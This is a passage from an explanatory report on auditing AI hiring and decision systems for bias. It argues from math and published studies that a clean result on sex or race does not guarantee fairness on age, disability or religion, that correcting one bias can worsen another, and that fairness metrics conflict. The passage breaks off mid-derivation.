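Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and half of each group is under 40. A system interviews 50 men and 50 women, all under 40. The selection rate is 10 percent for each sex, but 20 percent for applicants under 40 and zero for those 40 or older. That is the largest difference in selection rates between the two age groups that is possible with 100 interviews.

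### How much overlap is enough?

When two attributes do overlap, the result for one limits the possible gap on the other. Let r(S) be the selection rate of a group S, |S| its size, and |S∩T| the number of its members who also belong to a group T. Suppose S is at least as large as T. Their rates differ most if the system selects everyone in S who is outside T, and nobody in T. Then r(T) = 0 and

r(S) = (|S| − |S∩T|) / |S| = 1 − |S∩T| / |S|

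Selecting some of the shared members as well would not widen the gap, because each of them raises the rate of the smaller group by at least as much as that of the larger. In the opposite direction, the worst case is a system that selects everyone in T and nobody else, and it produces a gap of the same size. For any two groups, therefore:

|r(S) − r(T)| ≤ 1 − |S∩T| / max(|S|, |T|)

Now let attribute A divide the applicants into A₁ and A₀, and attribute B divide them into B₁ and B₀. The gap on B is the sum of three differences:

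r(B₁) − r(B₀) = [r(B₁) − r(A₁)] + [r(A₁) − r(A₀)] + [r(A₀) − r(B₀)]

The middle bracket is the gap on A, which the auditor has measured. The inequality above limits the other two, so the gap on B can't exceed the gap on A plus

(1 − |A₁∩B₁| / max(|A₁|, |B₁|)) + (1 − |A₀∩B₀| / max(|A₀|, |B₀|))

Suppose an auditor knows when 1,000 applicants graduated but not how old they are. Half graduated in the past 15 years, half are under 40, and the two attributes agree for 95 percent of applicants. Of the 500 recent graduates, 475 are under 40, so each of the two extra terms is 1 − 475/500 = 0.05. The age gap can therefore be at most the graduation gap plus 0.10.

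That sounds reassuring, but 10 percentage points is a lot when an employer interviews few people. In this example the system interviews 10 percent of recent graduates and 10 percent of earlier ones:

| | Applicants | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates under 40 | 475 | 50 |
| Recent graduates over 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Earlier graduates under 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Earlier graduates over 40 | 475 | 25 |

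Of the 500 applicants under 40, 75 (15 percent) get interviews, compared with 25 (5 percent) of the 500 over 40. The impact ratio is 1.0 for graduation date but 0.33 for age. A ratio of 1.0 for graduation date would guarantee an age gap in interview rates of no more than 2 percentage points only if the two attributes agreed for at least 99 percent of applicants.

If the attributes are independent, as age and sex were in the first example, only 250 of the 500 people in A₁ also belong to B₁. Each extra term is then 0.5, and together they add 1 to the bound. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound does not rule out any possible gap.

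Small groups are hard to protect by auditing for a different attribute, even when the overlap is as large as possible. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are disabled and all 100 are women. A system could select 40 of the 500 men for interview, 40 of the 400 other women and none of the disabled women. The selection rate would be 8 percent for both sexes.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, worked out the general version of this problem, in which an auditor has one dataset with decisions and a proxy, such as county of residence, and another that shows how the proxy relates to race. They proved that unless the proxy perfectly predicts either race or the decisions, even unlimited data can't determine the racial gap. The auditor can only calculate a range of possible gaps, which narrows as the proxy improves.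 For US mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies, the ranges were wide and all included zero. For an algorithm that doses warfarin, a blood thinner, the range was narrower because the genetic variants that affect the dose are also closely related to race. It was narrow enough to show that the algorithm recognised a need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others.

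An auditor could get a single answer by assuming that, among people with the same proxy value, decisions are unrelated to the protected attribute. Equal rates on A would then imply equal rates on B. But this assumes that the system has no separate bias on B, which is what the auditor wanted to find out. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for most real data.

### Race and sex in fourteen language models

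An auditor can therefore rarely deduce the result for one protected attribute from the result for another. Systems that pass on one attribute could still tend to pass on others, and the race and sex audit by Gao and colleagues is one of the larger sources of evidence on this.

The researchers created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. The names came from field experiments in which economists had sent fictitious applications to real employers. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The researchers also compared men and women for 13 of the 14 models. They checked their significance tests by resampling whole postings, since the four pairs for one posting are not independent.

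The table shows gaps in callback rates in percentage points. A positive gap means that White or male candidates had the higher rate, and an asterisk marks a gap that is significant at the 5 percent level.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68* |
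| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40* | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |

The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the sex gap for Gemma lose their significance after a correction for the number of models.

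The race gap of GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite for human recruiters at large US companies. They say later training reversed the bias, pushing models towards Black and female candidates, and then moved models towards neutrality as the methods matured. OpenAI's models fit this account, going from +2.12 on race in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But not all recent models are close to neutral. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit (April 2026), has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates.

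Gao and colleagues also report that the race and sex gaps are positively correlated across models, and suggest that a common mechanism in training affected both. They don't give a coefficient, but calculating it from the table gives 0.31 for the 13 models with both results (95 percent confidence interval about −0.3 to 0.7). Without GPT-3.5-turbo, it is −0.07. The positive correlation therefore depends on one old model, and among the later ones the size of the race gap doesn't predict the size of the sex gap.

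### From fourteen models to the next one

Suppose an auditor finds that a new model, similar to the 13 above, has no race gap. A standard regression then predicts a sex gap of 0.6 points in favour of women, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 4.7 points in favour of women to 3.4 in favour of men. If the auditor ignored the race result and used only the average and spread of the sex gaps, the interval would run from 4.9 points in favour of women to 3.1 in favour of men, so knowing the race result does not narrow it.

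Even a much stronger correlation of 0.9 would leave the spread of likely sex gaps at 44 percent of what it was without the race result (√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44).

Counting how many models passed each test leads to much the same conclusion. Four of the 13 models had no significant race gap, and three of those had a significant sex gap. Of the nine with a significant race gap, eight also had a significant sex gap. Claude 3 Haiku had no significant race gap but had the largest sex gap of all 13. It called back about 25 percent of candidates, so its gap of 5.8 points means it called back roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women. That is an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

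These calculations treat the models as independent, but they aren't, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Some of the differences between models may also come from the test. GPT-oss-120b called back 13 percent of candidates in the race comparison and 45 percent in the sex comparison, although the instructions were the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, and the choice between rating and ranking applicants mattered about as much as the names did.

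### Age, disability and religion

Developers are most likely to have already tested for race and sex bias, so age is a better test of whether a clean result for those attributes extends to others. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured bias on all three in ten open-weight models. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy, over 76 occupations and 121,600 trials. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date, with the date implying an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58.

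Five of the ten models had no significant race gap, but all ten favoured younger applicants. The table lists the five models that were clean on race, followed by GLM 4, which was clean on sex.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women | Younger minus older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 0 | 0 | +2* |
| Falcon H1 | 0 | −5* | +2* |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | −4* | +2* |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0 | −10* | +5* |
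| Olmo 3 | 0 | −2* | +9* |
| GLM 4 | −3* | 0 | +13* |

Ernie 4.5 would have passed an audit of both race and sex. GLM 4 treated men and women equally but had the largest age gap of the ten models. The race and sex gaps in this study have a correlation of about −0.45, calculated from the rounded figures. Gao and colleagues' data show the opposite sign. With ten models, neither −0.45 nor 0.31 would be distinguishable from zero.

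*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have examined disability less than race and sex. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) had five small or mid-sized models choose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One candidate said they had a disability, one said they did not, and one declined to answer. All five models most often chose the candidate without a disability. In a separate test with a man and a woman, the models mostly chose the woman.

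The models' explanations for these choices suggest why the two results differ. They described women as adding diversity, and often included the assumption that disabled people would need accommodations or adapt less well. Qwen2.5 comes closest to a clean result on sex. When both candidates disclosed a disability, it showed no significant preference between men and women in four occupations, including software developer and data scientist. But the preference for candidates without a disability held in every occupation. The models had to pick one of several otherwise identical candidates, so these preferences would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary screening.

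Outside hiring, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found some models that did well or badly on every attribute and others that did well on only one. Eleven models read transcripts of emergency calls and assigned each a priority on a five-level scale. For religion and race, one version of a transcript mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black suspect, and the other did not. For sex, one version described a man and the other a woman. The figures are average shifts in priority, ignoring direction.

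| Model | Religion | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.082 |

For Llama and DeepSeek, the result on any one attribute would have been a fair guide to the others. Claude was slightly better than average on race, but its shift on religion was more than twice the average. Much of that shift came from one call about a man loitering near a monument, to which Claude gave a much *lower* priority when the caller described him as Muslim. UI-TARS did well on sex and badly on race. Each attribute had only five scenarios, and these differed between attributes, so some of these contrasts may come from the calls rather than the attributes.

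### Is a pass a sign of careful development?

A defender of the audit can argue that a pass on sex is evidence about age, though not proof. Biases on different attributes often have a common source, such as labels from prejudiced recruiters, and a pass suggests that this source is absent. A pass also suggests that the developer was careful, and a careful developer has probably checked other attributes too.

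A simple model shows how much this could be worth. Suppose half of all systems come from careful developers and have a 20 percent chance of bias on any given attribute. The other half come from careless developers and have a 60 percent chance. Apart from this difference, biases on sex and age are unrelated, and the audit makes no mistakes. Before the audit, the chance of an age bias is 40 percent. Careful developers pass on sex 80 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent, so after a pass the chance that the developer is careful is

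0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

The chance of an age bias falls to 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.6, or 33 percent.

One objection is that developers know which attributes auditors test. If careless developers adjust their systems until these also pass on sex 80 percent of the time, and change nothing else, a pass no longer separates careful developers from careless ones, and the chance of an age bias stays at 40 percent. If they adjust their systems until these always pass, a pass raises the chance of an age bias slightly, to 42 percent. Similarly, pymetrics released only hiring models that met the four-fifths threshold for race and sex, so knowing that a released model met it gave no evidence about age.

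Different biases can share a cause. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score Japanese-format résumés under men's and women's names. All five gave women higher scores, four of them significantly. The paper reports one proposed explanation, that training on human ratings overcorrects for text that favours men. Such overcorrection could affect many models and, as Gao and colleagues suggest, could plausibly happen with race too. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models with a significant gap, had no sex gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, so a clean result may not hold even for the same attribute in another setting.

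If common causes and careful development mattered much, models that pass on one attribute should do noticeably better on others. In the data from Bone and colleagues, the five models without a race gap favoured younger applicants by an average of 4 points, and the other five by 7. The difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from ten models, all biased on age. Gao and colleagues' evidence is about as weak, with sex gaps in three of the four models that passed on another attribute and eight of the nine that did not. The data are compatible with a small benefit like the one in the example, but they show that passing on one attribute does not come close to guaranteeing a pass on another.

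The evidence for the reply is also indirect. The dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues showed that training can improve what a model associates with a named group while leaving its response to the group's dialect almost unchanged. Guey and colleagues suggest that their results may have a similar cause, with developers having worked harder on explicit descriptions of race than on religious dress. They add that the data can't separate this from other explanations, such as a turban or hijab being a more distinctive signal than the words "Black man". Ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) rejected the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. An auditor who relied on such questions would not have predicted the age gaps that Bone and colleagues found in callbacks, though the task was different.

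Bone and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, from before its developer trained it to follow instructions. The base version of IBM's Granite 4 favoured White applicants by 6.5 points and had no age gap. The finished version favoured Black applicants by 1 point and younger applicants by 10. In Olmo 3, a small race gap disappeared and the age gap grew from 5 points to 9. One would expect this pattern if developers attended to race and overlooked age, but it doesn't prove that they did. In the intermediate versions of Olmo that its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes, both changes appeared at the stage where the model learns from example answers. That stage also made the model much better at matching applicants to vacancies, so the age gap may be a by-product of learning to judge applicants.

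When an auditor can't test a model for bias on one attribute, other models' results on that attribute are better evidence than the model's own results on other attributes. Developers share training data and methods, and Bone and colleagues found that the finished models resembled one another in their biases more than the base models did. An auditor also has reason to expect age and disability biases in any system that learns from records of human hiring, because a meta-analysis cited by Keita and colleagues, covering field experiments published from 2005 to 2020, found that discrimination against older and disabled candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. The age gaps in the other nine models would have given an auditor reason to suspect age bias in Ernie 4.5, even though its results on race and sex were clean.

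## Does correcting one bias create others?

A developer who finds a sex bias will usually try to correct it. The correction changes some of the system's decisions, and those changes may affect people of different races or ages unequally. A spillover is a change in bias on one attribute that results from an intervention aimed at another, and it can be helpful or harmful. An earlier finding of no age bias may therefore no longer hold after the correction for sex.

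### Moving a gap from sex to race

One correction, reject-option classification, changes a model's least certain decisions without changing the model. Near the cut-off, it accepts members of the disadvantaged group and rejects members of the advantaged group.

Suppose an employer has 400 applicants, and its model tends to score White men highest and non-White women lowest. Non-White men and White women score in between, so most borderline cases come from these two groups. The employer then corrects for sex, and the correction rejects 20 non-White men who had just made the cut and accepts 20 White women who had just missed it.

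| Applicants interviewed | Before | After correcting for sex |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Non-White men | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| White women | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Non-White women | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Men / women | 50% / 30% | 40% / 40% |
| White / non-White | 50% / 30% | 60% / 20% |

The sex gap is gone, but the race gap has grown from 20 to 40 points, and the impact ratio for race has fallen from 0.60 to 0.33. The non-White women, who were worst off at the start, are no better off.

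Chen and colleagues explain the poor results of reject-option classification this way in experiments they presented in 2024. When they used the method to correct bias on one attribute, fairness on the other fell in 85.0 percent of the scenarios they tested.

### How often corrections spill over

Chen and colleagues tested 11 correction methods. Some change the training data, some change the training procedure, and others, like reject-option classification, change the finished model's decisions. The researchers applied each method to four types of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks) on five datasets. Two datasets concerned healthcare use, and the others concerned income, reoffending and loan default. Each dataset had two protected attributes, usually sex and race. The researchers corrected for each in turn and measured fairness on the other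 in three ways, which gave 120 scenarios per method. They repeated everything 20 times with new random splits of the data.

Correcting bias on one attribute reduced fairness on an attribute the method ignored in 57.5 percent of scenarios, on average across methods. The worst method, Fair-SMOTE, did so in 88.3 percent. It adds artificial training records until the groups are balanced on the chosen attribute, which can make the data less balanced on another. For example, if most of the successful women in the records are White, adding more records like theirs also adds successful White people.

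The average of 57.5 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because a correction that nudged the other gap at random would widen it about half the time, and the count includes changes of any size. Chen and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which the harm was statistically significant and had a "large" effect, and these made up 29.1 percent. "Large" here describes how consistent the harm was, and means that the corrected run was less fair in roughly 71 percent or more of comparisons with an uncorrected run. The risk depends heavily on the method. Five of the 11 methods did this kind of harm in under 5 percent of scenarios, while three, including Fair-SMOTE and reject-option classification, did it in over 60 percent.

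Whether correcting one bias worsens another may also depend on how the attributes are related. If every woman in a dataset were non-White and every man White, closing the sex gap would close the race gap too. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where members of the advantaged group on one attribute tended to belong to the advantaged group on the other. Across their ten combinations of dataset and target attribute, harm tended to be less frequent where this overlap was greater (rank correlation −0.640).

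That result is only just significant at the 5 percent level, and the ten combinations come from just five datasets. The overlap was also tiny in every case, with correlations between the two attributes from −0.069 to 0.101. The two healthcare datasets had almost the same overlap, yet corrections harmed the other attribute in 64 to 74 percent of scenarios in one dataset and 49 to 52 percent in the second. The argument about perfectly overlapping attributes is sound, but these data are weak evidence that small differences in overlap matter.

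Overlap between groups also makes spillovers harder to measure. If the older people in a dataset are mostly men, a correction for sex will change the average outcome for older people even if it does nothing about age. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which presents a correction method for assistants that interpret images, deals with this by comparing age groups within the same race and sex. Measured this way, each attribute's gap shrank most when the researchers corrected for that attribute. This pattern was less clear when they averaged over everyone.

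### Corrections to language models

The broadest test on language models comes from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They tried four corrections on ten models:

- telling the model to avoid a given stereotype
- finding the direction in the model's internal activity that separates, say, "he is" from "she is", and removing it at one layer
- removing that direction at the last five layers
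- editing some of the model's weights

They aimed each correction at gender, race, religion or profession, which made 160 interventions, and then tested the model on all four.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations. One is stereotypical, one contradicts the stereotype and one is irrelevant. A coherence score records how often the model finds a relevant continuation more likely than the irrelevant one. A stereotype score records how often it finds the stereotypical continuation more likely than the one that contradicts it, so 50 percent is ideal. StereoSet combines the two:

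combined score = coherence × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

The combined score improved significantly on the target in 33 of the 160 interventions (20.6 percent). It got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of the 480 tests on attributes the intervention had not targeted.

Most of the interventions failed on their own target too, so the results don't show a simple trade-off in which reducing one bias worsens others. Corrections aimed at profession lowered the combined score for profession by an average of 3.16 points. A loss of coherence can lower this score even when stereotyping stays the same. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72, which drops to 64 if its coherence falls to 80. Seven of the ten models did lose coherence on average, and smaller models generally lost more. Some of the 31.5 percent may therefore reflect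 general damage to the model, which would lower its score on every attribute.

General damage can't explain everything. Looking at the stereotype score alone, Chand and colleagues still found many interventions that reduced stereotyping on the target and increased it elsewhere. They attribute this to models not storing gender, race and religion separately. Text about religion often mentions gender roles and ethnicity, so changing how a model represents one of these disturbs the others.

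The researchers found the largest spillovers, both good and bad, in religion. But the test has only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race, so a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect. The three most beneficial spillovers all came from editing the model's weights. Coherence also improved in two of them but fell by more than 20 percent in the third.

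Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested a correction closer to what developers do. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to prefer the better of two answers to questions about gender. The questions came from BBQ, the benchmark on which GPT-4 did well in the study by Bai and colleagues. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, and the right answer to those is that there isn't enough information. The other half include the missing facts, so the model should name a person.

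After this training, accuracy over all questions rose for every attribute in all three models, but separating the two kinds of question reveals a problem with physical appearance.

| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, all questions | +6.5 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Appearance, enough information | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |
| Appearance, ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
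| Race, ambiguous | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |

The training may have made the models more likely to name someone, which improves accuracy when the text supports an answer but reduces it when the text doesn't. On questions about race, the models also got better at recognising ambiguity, but on those about appearance they guessed more. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have reported an improvement.

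Most spillovers were beneficial. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about attributes other than the one trained on rose in 19 of 27 results and fell in eight, counting transgender identity separately. Five of the falls were significant. Three of these were for appearance, and the other two were for sexual orientation and disability, both in Llama.

The gains and losses in accuracy may not all reflect changes in bias. Paraschou and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same benchmark, so some of the gains may come from learning how BBQ questions work. Before training, Mistral also failed to answer in the required format on about 5 to 10 percent of questions for most attributes, and training largely fixed this. Qwen almost always used the right format from the start, and its gains were the smallest. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of bias. A model that names each person equally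 often in answer to ambiguous questions is wrong every time, but it isn't favouring anyone. The falls in accuracy on appearance show that the models guessed more, but not whom they chose.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and there seem to be no comparable tests on the large commercial models of 2026. Correction may do less general damage to larger models than Chand and colleagues saw, but it could still shift bias from one attribute to another. In the closest evidence, Olmo 3's age gap grew as its race gap disappeared, and Gao and colleagues found that race and sex gaps had reversed in newer models. But developers change a great deal between versions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a correction.

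### Removing one shortcut exposes another

Spillovers can also arise between unrelated attributes when a model relies on several shortcuts (features that predict well in training but fail elsewhere) and a developer removes only some of them.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this by training models to distinguish pictures of city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95 percent of cars had a matching background, such as an alley for a hatchback, and, independently, 95 percent had a matching object nearby, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. A model could therefore classify nearly all the pictures correctly from the background or object alone, and both cues were wrong in only 0.25 percent of pictures. Methods for reducing reliance on one cue tended to increase reliance on the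 other.

The same researchers also found a shortcut that nobody had listed. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contains many pictures of cardboard cartons with a Chinese watermark, and models had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture reduced the accuracy of one widely used model from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. A developer correcting for background and texture, the better-known shortcuts, would have had no reason to correct for watermarks too.

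Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out mathematically when removing a shortcut hurts someone. The analysis uses a simple model that adds up evidence. The strength of each feature depends on p, the share of training examples in which it points to the right answer:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a hiring model uses one genuine qualification, a current certificate, that points to the right answer 88 percent of the time. It also uses two shortcuts, attendance at a favoured college (82 percent) and the absence of a career break (92 percent). The three features have strengths of about 2.0, 1.5 and 2.4, respectively. The model adds the strengths of the features in an applicant's favour, subtracts the strengths of those against them, and accepts anyone with a total above zero. The table shows the totals for applicants who have the certificate and should all be accepted.

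| Qualified applicants | No correction | College removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured college, no break | 5.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Other college, no break | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Favoured college, career break | 1.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Other college, career break | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.0 |

Removing the college shortcut makes the model reject qualified people from favoured colleges who took a career break, because their college had been making up for the break. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support and shows that it changes a decision exactly when the applicant's total before the correction is above zero but no greater than the strength of the removed shortcut. Here the total was 1.1 and the shortcut's strength was 1.5.

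Career breaks count for 2.4 both before and after the correction, so the model doesn't rely on them more heavily. This differs from the usual description of the problem, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. In either case, an auditor would see a similar widening of the gap between people with and without a career break.

However, the lowest total in the table never falls as the developer removes more shortcuts (−1.9, then −0.4, then 2.0), and Alavi proves that this always holds in the simple model. The developer doesn't have to find every shortcut, because the model accepts every qualified applicant once the genuine qualification outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. But if an employer ranks applicants and interviews only the top few, even a weak shortcut can change who gets an interview.

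Experiments with real photographs of birds matched the theory. The model could use two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Alavi removed the background shortcut by randomly replacing the backgrounds in the training pictures. Accuracy then fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading. But accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Removing both shortcuts raised it to 98.2 percent.

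Another experiment, with pictures of cats and dogs, bears more directly on biases that nobody has listed. The developer corrected for four of eight shortcuts and treated the other four as unknown. The correction lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the unknown shortcuts were misleading.

Faulty corrections can do further damage. A developer might edit training résumés to hide career breaks and accidentally delete relevant experience too. Alavi imitated such errors by sometimes pasting in a bird of the other type without changing the label. When only the background shortcut had been removed and 5 percent of the edits had this fault, the worst-off group's accuracy dropped from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. Faulty edits did less harm when both shortcuts had been removed.

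### Correcting several attributes together

The obvious response is to correct for every known attribute at once, since correcting for one at a time can fail if the second correction undoes the first. Reweighting, for example, gives each training record a weight that depends on the person's group and label. Suppose women are half of past applicants, and 20 percent of all applicants were capable. If sex and capability were unrelated, capable women would make up 10 percent of the records. If they make up only 6 percent, each of their records gets a weight of 10/6, or about 1.67. A developer who then calculates new weights for race will overwrite the weights for sex. Calculating one set of weights for every combination of race and sex, such as Black women and White women, avoids this.

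Chen and colleagues tested all 11 methods on correcting for two attributes at once. They measured the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as White men and non-White women. Reweighting reduced this gap in 90.0 percent of scenarios, and a method that combines separate models for accuracy and for each attribute reduced it in 98.3 percent. Reject-option classification reduced it in only 6.7 percent. The best methods need access to the training data, which an employer that buys a hiring tool may not have. The most successful method that changes only the finished model's decisions reduced the gap in 85.0 percent of scenarios.

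Joint correction cost little extra accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 2.4 percent of its original value when the methods corrected two attributes, compared with 2.1 percent for one. But the loss in F1-score roughly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7 percent. For the favourable outcome, the F1-score is

F1 = 2 × capable people accepted / (people accepted + capable people)

The two measures can diverge when few people are capable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are capable, and a model accepts 180 people, 120 of them capable. It makes 140 mistakes, so its accuracy is 86 percent, and its F1-score is 240/380, or 0.63. After a correction it accepts only 120 people, 90 of them capable. It still makes 140 mistakes, but its F1-score has fallen to 180/320, or 0.56. The employer now misses 110 capable people instead of 80, and the accuracy figure gives no hint of it. (Chen and colleagues average the F1-score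 over both outcomes, which makes such changes look smaller.)

Most of the doubling comes from prejudice remover, a method that adds a penalty for discrimination during training. It lost 3.4 percent of its F1-score when correcting one attribute and 10.4 percent when correcting two. The average loss for the other ten methods rises only from about 0.6 to 0.9 percent. With reweighting, the F1-score was slightly better after correcting two attributes jointly than after correcting one. So a developer who chooses the method well can apparently correct two attributes with little loss in F1-score. The experiments corrected at most two attributes, and they don't show what happens to a third that the developer leaves out.

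*Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attribute that its correction left out, using two 7-billion-parameter models that handle both text and images. Existing methods, which set a separate target for each attribute, often made the models fairer on one attribute and less fair on another. One such method made a model's descriptions of images fairer by sex and age but less fair by race, with the measure of distortion for race rising from 0.25 to 0.34.

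Their alternative looks for what the biases have in common. They compared a model's internal activity for "male CEO" and "female CEO", then for "male nurse" and "female nurse", and so on. If the model represented sex without stereotypes, the difference should be about the same for every occupation. The researchers therefore treated the average difference as legitimate knowledge about sex, and the departures from it as bias:

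bias for an occupation = difference for that occupation − average difference

They did the same for race and age, found the patterns that recurred across all three, and removed those patterns from the model.

The correction improved fairness on all three attributes in text and images. It also reduced socioeconomic bias, which Lin and colleagues had left out of the correction. On a scale where 0 means that a model describes richer and poorer people in the same way, one model's score fell from 0.35 to 0.32 when they edited its weights and to 0.28 when they retrained it. This supports the idea that some biases share a source within a model, so correcting several known ones can reduce one that nobody targeted. But the improvement was modest compared with that from prompts in which people had specified the groups by hand, which brought the score down to 0.11. The researchers also tested only one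 attribute that they had left out, and more similar descriptions of rich and poor people don't necessarily lead to fairer hiring decisions.

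## Can a system pass a fairness metric and still be unfair to the group tested?

A developer who corrects a system for sex bias has to choose a measure of bias, and closing the gap on one measure can open a gap on another. A system that passes an audit on one measure can therefore still be unfair to the group the auditor tested.

### Why the metrics conflict

The best-known dispute over metrics concerns COMPAS, the program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that links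 four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that has the outcome the system tries to predict.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people selected who have the outcome.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the system selects.

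For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose a hiring tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both sexes, and that 50 percent of male applicants and 25 percent of female applicants are capable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Capable | 50 | 25 |
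| Capable and interviewed | 40 | 20 |
| Not capable but interviewed | 10 | 5 |
| Not capable in total | 50 | 75 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

The identity gives the same rates:

Men: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Women: 0.25/0.75 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.067

Four in five of the men interviewed are capable of doing the job, and the same is true of the women. Capable men and women also have the same chance of getting an interview. But a man who can't do the job is three times as likely to be interviewed as a woman who can't. The employer could equalise the interview rates for incapable men and women only by letting one of the other two measures differ between the sexes.

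In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. The false-positive rates were 45 and 23 percent, and the false-negative rates were 28 and 48 percent. Putting these figures into the identity gives PPVs of about 62 and 59 percent, so defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups. Even if both groups had a PPV of 60 percent and a false-negative rate of 40 percent, the difference in base rates would have produced false-positive rates of 42 and 26 percent.

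Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people who don't reoffend differs between Black and White defendants by that fixed amount times the gap in their false-positive rates. If the label adds ten months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve 2.2 months more on average than White ones.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that risk scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without the outcome do too.

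A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of capable people and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same for men and women. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

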